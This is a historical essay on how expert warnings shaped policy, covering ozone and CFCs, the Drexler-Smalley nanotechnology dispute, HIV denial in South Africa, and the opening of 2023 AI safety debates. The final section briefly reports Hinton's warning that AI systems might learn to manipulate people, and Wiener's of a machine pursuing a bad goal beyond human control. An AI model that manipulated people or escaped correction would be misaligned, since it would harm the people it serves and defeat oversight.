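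Part of the error arose because governments had agreed to phase out CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, to protect the ozone layer.

### Ozone: an alarm that led to a binding treaty

James Lovelock, the British chemist who first found CFCs throughout the atmosphere, thought them harmless. He had invented a detector sensitive enough to measure them at a few parts in 100 billion, and he took it on a voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972. In *Nature* in 1973 he wrote that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He later said he had meant a toxic hazard, and he was right that CFCs do not poison people at such concentrations. But his expertise was in measuring the gases, and nobody had yet worked out where they ended up.

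Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered exactly that. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group, found that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

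The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland published the argument in June 1974 and soon called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, though they had no measurements showing that the ozone layer was shrinking.

Industry representatives and other sceptics argued that ozone depletion was not real, did not matter, or came from volcanoes (Oreskes and Conway, *Merchants of Doubt*, 2010). Congress nevertheless moved to restrict CFCs in spray cans in 1977, three years after the warning. Molina and Rowland deserve much of the credit, though perhaps only for bringing the decision forward. Two other American scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had independently worked out how chlorine destroys ozone, and someone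 would probably have soon linked CFCs to the process.

An international treaty took another decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. No model had predicted this, because chemists had not realised that reactions on icy clouds would speed up the destruction. Molina and Rowland had been right about the mechanism but had underestimated how bad the damage could get. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the thinning, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of the main CFCs.

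A warning about carbon dioxide could not have worked the same way. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986 as it looked for substitutes it could sell. People could easily give up spray cans, and they already feared skin cancer. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and the worst effects of burning them lay decades away. The ozone negotiators also had a specific remedy they could strengthen later, and in 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs. Scientists now expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

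## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006: a dispute over who spoke for the field

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, warned about a machine that nobody had built, whereas Molina and Rowland had warned about gases that factories were already making. A Nobel laureate who also described his work as nanotechnology replied that such a machine could never be built.

Nanotechnology now means almost any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), including computer chips, coatings and fine powders. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made it widely known, but used it for a far more ambitious idea, molecular assemblers. These would be machines small enough to hold reactive molecules in exact positions and so control which chemical bonds form. Chemists usually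 mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions. An assembler would put each piece where a program specified, and could build a huge range of structures, including another assembler.

The original plan depended on assemblers that could copy themselves. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. If it copied itself first, 60 doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which together could assemble the same amount in under a thousandth of a second.

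The same arithmetic made replicators dangerous. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be nearly 69 billion of them, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first. A replicator that could live on sunlight, air and plants might not run out until it had destroyed most of the living world. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

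Drexler thought people could manage the danger. In a letter introducing *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) recalled explaining in 1986 that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials, so they could not survive in the wild. He also believed that somebody would eventually build assemblers, and he wanted the United States and its allies to do it first, so he saw the danger as a reason for more research.

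Physics sets some limits on grey goo. Robert Freitas, a researcher who shared Drexler's interests, published a first quantitative estimate of them in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* in 2000. Replicators give off heat as they work, so fast ones would be easy to detect. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, which would leave some time to respond if a defence existed.

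### Joy's essay and the calls for a halt

For 14 years the warning circulated mainly among technology enthusiasts and novelists. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) found at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology from 1985 to 2000, but only 183 mentions of the word in a database of popular print media for 1999.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He considered these technologies more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because developing them would not require a huge research complex, according to The Register's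 *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research altogether.

Joy was known for his work in software and knew no more chemistry than many of his readers. He took the technical claims from Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but his standing as one of the architects of modern computing made it hard for newspapers to call him an enemy of technology. Mentions of nanotechnology rose to 423 in 2000 and above 1,750 in 2003, though Joy was only one cause. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a large federal research programme, a few months before the essay appeared, and Michael Crichton's 2002 bestseller *Prey* was about swarms of murderous nanobots.

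Neither Drexler nor Kurzweil wanted relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, did want a halt. In January 2003 it called for a shutdown of all research on molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, and separately for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). No government adopted either proposal. Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, who could stop their own experiments, ETC had to persuade other researchers to stop theirs, and those researchers saw no reason to.

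### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was also a leading advocate of the NNI. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology. In September 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible, for two reasons:

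- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. Fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atom being moved would bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler often could not let go in the right place.

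Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. The magazine Chemical & Engineering News published it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003, *Nanotechnology*). Drexler replied to both objections that his assemblers had no such fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. The method also relies on stickiness. In one reaction that Drexler's colleague Ralph Merkle studied by computer, a tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, where the atom bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the atom, and pulls away to break the other.

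Smalley took this as an admission that fingers would not work, and said they would also fail for larger building blocks. He then asked what an assembler would use instead. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins. Smalley agreed that tools like these could do precise chemistry, but he believed they worked only in water. An assembler that needed water, he argued, could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern industry. If it did not need water, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

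Drexler replied that he had meant enzymes as a comparison and was not proposing to use them. He now described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and mechanical arms of various sizes, containing no living cells and no roaming nanobots. Machinery would steer each reaction, as a solvent helps to do in a liquid, by keeping each molecule away from everything except its intended partner and repeatedly bringing the two together at the best angle. Spare parts and backup systems would deal with breakdowns.

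Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that all the atoms near the reaction have to move in a coordinated way, and that a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler never proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of molecular manufacturing from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, cites a 1984 paper in Science showing that many enzymes work in organic solvents. Some also act on vapours. But an enzyme that works without water cannot build diamond or steel, so this finding did not show that Drexler's factory would work.

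Smalley's last objection was his best, and nobody has settled it. Drexler had calculated that machinery could make suitable reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer. Such reliability would be essential, because a device of a billion atoms built with one mistake per million steps would contain about a thousand faults. Chemists could find out how many reactions were that reliable only by trying them. In 2003 a group in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone. This showed that some suitable reactions existed, but it was a long way from a factory. Nobody has yet built an assembler, which we would expect whether Smalley was right or the job was merely very hard and few people tried.

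In his closing letter, Smalley moved on from chemistry and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the 30 were deeply worried.

### Who counted as a founder?

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat the exchange as "boundary work", the effort to establish whose research belongs to a field and who may speak for it. They argue that both men used the magazine for this purpose, and that its journalists used the men in turn by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to a choice between two opposed positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. The magazine's framing supports this reading, because it asked whether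 assemblers were "physically possible", a yes-or-no question, when the two men actually disagreed about how many reactions machinery could control and how reliably.

Neither man was a founder of the whole field. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Jones (2011) traces nanotechnology to many older specialities, including precision engineering, materials science and the chemistry of fine particles. Drexler made the name famous and had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he had never belonged to any of the scientific communities that did the laboratory work. Smalley had made one of the best-known discoveries in nanoscale chemistry, but like everyone else, he had no experience with assemblers. Reporters could present either man as the expert. Officials mostly listened to Smalley, who had a Nobel Prize and the support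 of other chemists.

### What the government funded and what it studied

Federal agencies spent $270 million through the NNI at its launch and $961 million in 2004, according to Bennett and Sarewitz. The Foresight Institute reported that none of this money went directly to molecular manufacturing and that none of the two dozen talks at the NNI's 2003 conference discussed it. The complaint came from the losing side of the dispute, but Bennett and Sarewitz also describe Smalley and Mikhail Roco, who led the NNI, as highly antagonistic to Drexler's ideas.

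Smalley's opposition probably explains only part of this. The NNI coordinated the agencies' research but did not award grants itself, and most researchers were applying to work on materials, electronics and medicine. Jones points out that *Engines of Creation* gave laboratories few specific details to base a programme on. Without Smalley, Drexler's supporters might have won a small programme, but most of the money would still have gone to the same fields.

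The dispute shows most clearly in legislation. On 7 May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 405 to 19 for a nanotechnology bill. It called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including the main technical barriers and the likely timescale, according to Rawstern (2003), the editor of an online nanotechnology magazine. But the final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) called instead for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Industry was already using self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. A newsletter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* compared the study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Its writers had at first assumed that politicians had confused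 two similar terms.

The change was probably deliberate. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had backed the bill, told a reporter that supporters already knew self-assembly was possible. According to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he also said that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The published exchange with Smalley cannot have caused the change, because it appeared on 1 December, after both chambers had passed the final text and two days before President Bush signed it. Smalley's earlier campaign against assemblers may well have contributed.

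The law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also required a study of whether "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into the environment called for standards or guidelines, although Congress had dropped the question of whether anyone could build such machines. The programme also had to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Bennett and Sarewitz trace this wording to the concerns of a single representative, and think the provisions on social effects as a whole were a response to the debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. Research on social effects had received less than 0.4% of federal nanotechnology spending in the NNI's first four years, whereas 5% of the Human Genome Project's budget was reserved by law for comparable work.

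A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, carried out the required review. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee chose to go beyond self-assembly and consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. Despite the law's wording, Drexler got the independent assessment he had been asking for. The committee concluded that the performance of such systems could be calculated but not predicted with confidence, and it recommended experiments to test the calculations. Drexler welcomed this as the first informed judgement in 20 years. The result was fair, but it fell well short of endorsing his claim that existing theory already showed the factories would work.

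### Did Smalley dismiss the risk to protect funding?

The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of attacking assemblers because he feared that talk of danger would threaten the NNI, which funded his research. Bennett and Sarewitz offer a broader explanation of the critics' position, which they admit is speculation. They argue that if uncontrollable replicators were possible, giving up some research would be sensible. In their account, scientists found this unthinkable and so had to conclude that replicators were impossible.

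Smalley was fairly open about his concern over funding. In his open letter, Drexler quotes him urging that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the NNI should go forward. Baum also reports that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support. The most suspicious feature of his case is that his reasons kept changing while his conclusion stayed the same. He argued first from fingers, then from water, and finally from the short list of reactions.

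However, a chemist who sincerely found the idea absurd might also try one objection after another. Other scientists, including Jones, criticised Drexler's designs too. Drexler had interests of his own, since he chaired an institute devoted to molecular manufacturing and wanted a national programme to develop it. Concern for funding probably influenced when Smalley spoke and how absolute he was, but there is no good evidence that he doubted what he said about the chemistry.

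Smalley also did not need to prove that assemblers were impossible in order to calm people, because Drexler's 2003 letters contained a more modest reassurance that a factory fixed to a desk cannot escape and consume the environment.

### From grey goo to nanoparticles

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix developed that point in a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines and could be inherently safe. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), made this sound like a bigger retreat than it was. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but he now considered them unnecessary and therefore unlikely to be built by accident. He had already described factories without free-roaming replicators in a technical book in 1992, but far fewer people read it than *Engines of Creation*. He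 told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

By then the argument about risk had largely moved to nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and other products. When a material is divided into particles a thousand times smaller, the same weight has a thousand times more surface on which to react, and very small particles can enter cells. ETC had already called for a moratorium on these grounds in July 2002, citing reports of nanoparticles in the livers of laboratory animals, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002). In the House debate of May 2003, Representative Ralph Hall contrasted science-fiction worries with "very real issues" about the effects of nanosized particles on health and the environment, and warned researchers not to tell the public simply to trust them (Congressional Record,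 *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003).

In Britain, Prince Charles drew attention to nanotechnology in 2003, and newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Jones notes that their working group included social scientists, philosophers and representatives of campaigning organisations, a much broader group than the one that met at Asilomar.

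In July 2004 the group reported that it had found no evidence that self-replicating machines were a realistic near-term prospect, and it dealt with grey goo in an appendix. It took nanoparticles much more seriously, recommending that regulators treat them as new chemicals, that laboratories and factories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. As in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the group based its advice on a lack of evidence and asked for research to supply it. Later findings justified some of the caution. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice. Shorter or tangled nanotubes did not, so the danger depended on the particle's shape as well as its size.

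Smalley and Hall had both worried that frightened citizens would turn against the whole field, but surveys found little sign of this. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie reported that Americans knew little about nanotechnology and felt more hopeful than worried. In a 2007 paper, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 members of the public. The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits, but about 30% of them were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about pollution, compared with 15% of the public. The public worried more than the researchers about losing privacy and jobs.

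The differences were modest and do not show which group was right, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always play down the dangers of their own field. The researchers worried more than the public about effects that they or their colleagues could study in a laboratory. Their technical knowledge gave them much less of an advantage in judging risks to privacy and jobs.

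## HIV, 1987 to 2008: a pioneer's denial and South Africa's treatment policy

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an expert on retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. In 1970 his research on a cancer-causing bird virus led to the discovery of the first known cancer gene. The New York Review of Books noted that he belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and had received an NIH award for outstanding investigators. When other researchers identified a retrovirus, later named HIV, as the cause of AIDS, reporters had good reason to ask him about it.

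In *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987), a long paper in the journal Cancer Research, Duesberg argued that HIV was harmless. Others had already doubted that HIV caused AIDS, but Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, writes that people often date the denial movement from this paper. Smith adds that Duesberg's professional position gave his claims immediate credibility.

### Duesberg's argument and the evidence against it

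AIDS destroys the immune system, mainly by depleting white blood cells called CD4 T cells. Duesberg pointed out that retroviruses are common in healthy animals and usually do not kill the cells they infect. Tests found HIV in only a tiny fraction of patients' T cells, too few, he thought, to explain why the rest disappeared. Most viruses also cause illness before the body makes antibodies against them, whereas AIDS appeared years afterwards. He concluded that HIV was a passenger virus, present in patients but not the cause of AIDS, and later blamed the disease on recreational drugs, malnutrition and AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV.

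These objections were reasonable in 1987, because nobody could yet explain how the virus did its damage. By the mid-1990s researchers had answered them. They found far more infected cells in the lymph nodes than in the blood. In 1995 two groups gave patients new drugs that stopped HIV from copying itself, and the amount of virus in the blood fell sharply within days. The body must therefore have been making and destroying enormous numbers of virus particles every day during the years when the virus had seemed inactive.

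People with haemophilia provided a test of the rival explanations, because contaminated clotting products had infected some of them with HIV and not others. Sarah Darby and colleagues followed British patients and reported in Nature in 1995 that among those with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at about 8 per 1,000 in the uninfected but reached 81 per 1,000 in the infected by 1991–92. Both groups had haemophilia and had used clotting products, so neither the disease nor the products themselves could explain the difference. Poverty could not explain the African deaths either. *The Durban Declaration* (2000) cites a study in rural Uganda which found that people with HIV were 11 times more likely than others to die within five years.

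Duesberg's case against AZT was stronger than his case that HIV is harmless. Early doses were high and often caused anaemia, and a large trial found that giving AZT alone to infected people who were still well did not help them live longer. But from 1996 doctors combined several antiretrovirals, drugs that block HIV at different stages, and the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half in a year. If HIV were harmless, drugs designed to stop it should not have saved so many people.

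Duesberg's most famous supporter was Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a stretch of DNA millions of times. Mullis had never worked on AIDS, but he wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book *Inventing the AIDS Virus* and said that nobody could show him a paper proving that HIV caused the disease. Doctors used PCR to measure HIV in patients' blood, and those measurements helped predict who would fall ill.

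Duesberg's position damaged his career. *AIDS "Dissident" Seeks Redemption ... and a Cure for Cancer* (Lenzer) describes him as all but banished from science. That suggests he was sincere, though he held his view long after the evidence had turned against it.

### Mbeki's panel and the Durban Declaration

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in June 1999. That October he said that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then began to question whether HIV caused AIDS. He later said he had discovered the dissidents on the internet, according to POZ's *An International Incident*. In March 2000 his office confirmed that he had been in contact with David Rasnick, an American biochemist and ally of Duesberg.

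The government then invited 33 scientists from 14 countries to advise it on AIDS. More than a third were dissidents, including Duesberg and Rasnick. Mbeki opened the first meeting on 6 May by objecting to the idea that a scientific question could be closed, which he said sounded "like a biblical absolute truth". The Townsend Letter, an alternative-medicine magazine, reprinted the passage. For the second meeting, in July, orthodox members chose the South African paediatrician Jerry Coovadia to present the evidence on the cause of AIDS, but officials crossed his name off the list. In a diary published in the Mail & Guardian, a participant called Duesberg's presentation "amazingly intellectually shallow".

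Days later, Nature published the Durban Declaration, timed for an international AIDS conference in that city. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors had signed it, including 11 Nobel laureates, according to The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (2000). They called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous" and warned that continuing to doubt it would lead to deaths. Coovadia, who helped run the conference, said the drafters had used the "least offensive language" possible and that 160 South African scientists had signed, which he thought was most of the country's HIV researchers (Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000)).

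The Durban Declaration had little visible effect on Mbeki. His spokesman said that if the drafters sent it to the president's office, it would end up in a dustbin. At the Durban AIDS conference, Mbeki spoke mostly about poverty and said that a single virus could not be blamed for everything.

The Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel reported in March 2001. The panel said its members held "diametrically contrasting views", and the report printed separate recommendations from each side. One recommendation was to stop HIV testing until its relevance was proved, while another was to continue surveillance. The government said it would continue to base policy on the premise that HIV causes AIDS. Even so, panel members were by then guiding a three-phase investigation into HIV testing, which began by checking whether the tests were reliable, according to a government statement published by Polity (2001).

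### The nevirapine case

A mother can pass HIV to her baby during pregnancy, at birth or through breast milk. One tablet of the antiretroviral nevirapine for the mother in labour and a few drops for the baby within 72 hours of birth reduce the risk of transmission at birth. In a Ugandan trial, this treatment cut transmission by 47% compared with a very short course of AZT. In July 2000 the manufacturer offered nevirapine to South Africa free for five years. The government estimated that 70,000 children a year were catching HIV from their mothers.

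That August, the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, announced that each province would offer nevirapine at only two research sites. The first opened in May 2001, and together the sites were to cover about 10% of births in public hospitals. Doctors elsewhere in the public system could not prescribe the drug, although private doctors could. The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), which campaigned for access to HIV drugs, sued in August 2001 and won in the High Court that December. The government appealed.

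The judgment in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002) sets out the state's four reasons for the restriction, none of which denied that HIV causes AIDS:

- **Efficacy.** Officials argued that breastfeeding would undo the benefit. The judges found that it would infect only some of the babies, so nevirapine would still save many lives.
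- **Resistance.** A single dose might leave behind strains of HIV that the drug could not treat. The court thought this a small risk beside the likely death of an infected child.
- **Safety.** The court found no evidence that a single dose harmed anyone, and noted that the government was already giving it to thousands of mothers and babies.
- **Capacity.** Clinics lacked the counsellors, space and money for a full programme with formula milk and follow-up care. The judges replied that this was no reason to withhold the drug where staff could already test and counsel women.

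Resistance proved more serious than the judges expected. Later research found that nevirapine-based treatment often failed in women who started it within six months of the single dose. Doctors moved to combinations of drugs, but for a baby born in 2002 the usual alternative to nevirapine was no drug at all.

On 5 July 2002 the court ordered the government to lift the restriction and extend testing and counselling. The ruling did not cover lifelong treatment for adults. The cabinet did not approve a national plan for that until November 2003, after further campaigning.

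### How the estimate of 330,000 deaths works

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, by a Harvard group (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008), gives the best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delays. It compares the treatment South Africa provided from 2000 to 2005 with a programme the researchers thought the country could have run. In that programme, treatment reaches 5% of those who need it in 2000 and rises to 50% in 2005, as drugs become cheaper and foreign aid arrives. By 2005, Botswana had reached 85% and Namibia 71%.

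For each year, they took the number of AIDS deaths and multiplied it by the gap between feasible and actual coverage:

| Year | AIDS deaths | Feasible coverage | Actual coverage | Gap | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 5% | under 3% | 2% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 10% | under 3% | 7% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 20% | under 3% | 17% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 30% | 3% | 27% | 78,300 |
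| 2004 | 320,000 | 40% | under 10% | 30% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 50% | 23% | 27% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | | 334,300 |

A "life lost" here means a person who died without treatment that would have added an average of 6.7 years of life, so the total is about 2.2 million years.

The researchers calculated the losses among babies separately. They assumed 60,000 infections a year and multiplied them by the gap between feasible and actual nevirapine coverage and by the drug's 47% efficacy. In 2004, for example, 45% of mothers could have received the drug and 10% did, which gives 60,000 × 0.35 × 0.47, or 9,870 avoidable infections. The total over six years is about 35,500. At 45 years lost per child (a life expectancy of 48, minus 3 years of survival with HIV), these infections add another 1.6 million lost years of life.

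The result depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. The estimate falls to 226,800 deaths if coverage could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. Chigwedere and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the government's decisions. Gow (2009), in *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, also blames weak political commitment, but shows that the health system struggled once the money was available. Over the five years of the 2003 plan, the government spent $313 million less than the $1,915 million it had budgeted, mainly because provinces were slow to make changes and could not hire enough staff.

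More than half of the 334,300 deaths fall in 2004 and 2005, after the government had approved treatment. A president willing to provide treatment would probably have faced some of the same shortages. But a programme that started in 2000 would have had four more years to train people, so the earlier delay caused part of the later shortfall.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass separately compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and provided the drugs sooner. She estimated that matching the province nationwide could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. AIDSTruth, a website that opposes HIV denial, says the Harvard study confirms this. The two totals are similar but only loosely comparable, because Nattrass covered nine years and the Harvard study six, and the Western Cape had a better health service than most provinces.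 Still, both estimates, made with different comparisons, put the preventable deaths in the hundreds of thousands.

### How much of the delay came from Duesberg?

These figures are estimates of the harm done by a policy, and Duesberg's share of the responsibility is much harder to work out. The government was reluctant to provide the drugs before Mbeki became interested in the dissidents. In 1998, when Nelson Mandela was still president, the health minister refused to fund AZT for pregnant women because of the cost. Combination treatment cost around $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, far more than the public system could afford for millions of people.

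Cost became a much weaker explanation after that. Nevirapine was free, and in early 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. In 2002 the government obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for HIV treatment. Tshabalala-Msimang later promoted garlic, lemon juice and beetroot, sometimes as better than antiretrovirals, according to Chigwedere and colleagues.

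Distrust of drug companies also had a real basis. In 1998 about 40 of them sued South Africa over a law that would let it import cheaper medicines, and they dropped the case only in 2001. One description of the panel's task, quoted in Journ-AIDS's *2000*, included finding out "what the profit-takers cannot tell us". But people could oppose the industry without doubting that HIV causes AIDS. TAC also distrusted the companies and supported the government in that lawsuit, while demanding the drugs.

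Mbeki's statements suggest a more political motive. In a letter to world leaders in April 2000, he compared the pressure to shun the dissidents with the apartheid government's treatment of its opponents. In a 2001 lecture, he attacked people who, he said, saw Africans as promiscuous carriers of germs. The standard account of AIDS in Africa, which emphasized sex, sounded to him like an old racist insult. Explaining the epidemic by poverty instead put the blame on colonialism and apartheid.

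Mbeki therefore seems to have found the dissidents because he was already looking for another explanation, but they still made a difference. In 1997 he had championed Virodene, a supposed AIDS drug made from an industrial solvent, over the objections of South Africa's medicines regulator, but he had not publicly doubted that HIV caused AIDS. By 2000 he had an argument that antiretrovirals were poisons aimed at a harmless virus, which made withholding them look like protecting patients. Other dissidents could have supplied this argument, but few of them had Duesberg's credentials, and without him the panel would have been harder to present as a meeting of equals.

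The state's court papers are weak evidence that denial played no part. Health department officials signed them, neither the minister nor her provincial counterparts testified, and a lawyer was unlikely to advise the government to dispute the cause of AIDS in court. Most likely, cost and weak clinics explain much of the delay up to 2000, and Mbeki's doubts explain much of the resistance afterwards. Nobody can say how many of the 334,300 deaths would still have occurred if Duesberg had stayed silent.

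### Why a rejected theory could still win

To influence policy in South Africa, Duesberg needed to convince only Mbeki, who appointed the health minister and led a party with about two-thirds of the seats in parliament, rather than the thousands of researchers in his own field who could test his claims. Few of Mbeki's colleagues contradicted him in public, but Malegapuru Makgoba, who headed the country's Medical Research Council, did. According to a history published by the council, Makgoba accused the government of "retreating behind revisionist theories" and showed the panel figures on the sharp rise in deaths among young adults since 1990.

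Like the congressional hearings that featured climate sceptics, the panel made a field look more divided than it was. The Durban Declaration corrected that impression for most readers, but Mbeki already suspected that scientists were enforcing an orthodoxy, and the declaration's 5,000 signatures may have looked to him like further evidence of this.

The people who changed the policy could act without convincing Mbeki. Judges could give orders, some provinces ran their own programmes, and TAC could organise protests and bring lawsuits. In April 2002, with the nevirapine appeal pending, the cabinet publicly restated that its policy assumed HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki lost office in September 2008 over an unrelated dispute in his party, and the new health minister, Barbara Hogan, said plainly that HIV causes AIDS. aidsmap's *HIV treatment in South Africa has had "astounding" benefits* reported a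 later modelling estimate that each person who started treatment in South Africa between 2004 and 2011 gained 11 to 13 years of life.

Duesberg died in January 2026. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, quoted him approvingly in a 2021 book about the government scientist Anthony Fauci. Smith notes that Kennedy claimed in the book to take no position on whether HIV causes AIDS, but later wrote in it that he believed HIV was a cause.

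## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025: pioneers on both sides of the first safety laws

Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal too fast for anyone to stop it. Five years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, predicted that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Governments did nothing about these warnings. No machine of the time came close to what the three men described, and none of them offered a proposal that a legislature could have passed.

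### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The danger seemed much closer after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on such networks.

In May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google to speak more freely. Days later he told a conference that he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason, and that they might learn to manipulate people. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he said, as Fortune reported. He risked less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, but he had little to gain from frightening people about AI. He had even invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan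 Gomez, called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Gomez could also claim to be a founder, having co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

Bengio had already signed an open letter that March asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest. None of the leading companies paused. Most of the signers were asking others to stop, whereas the molecular biologists of 1974 had agreed to halt some of their own experiments.

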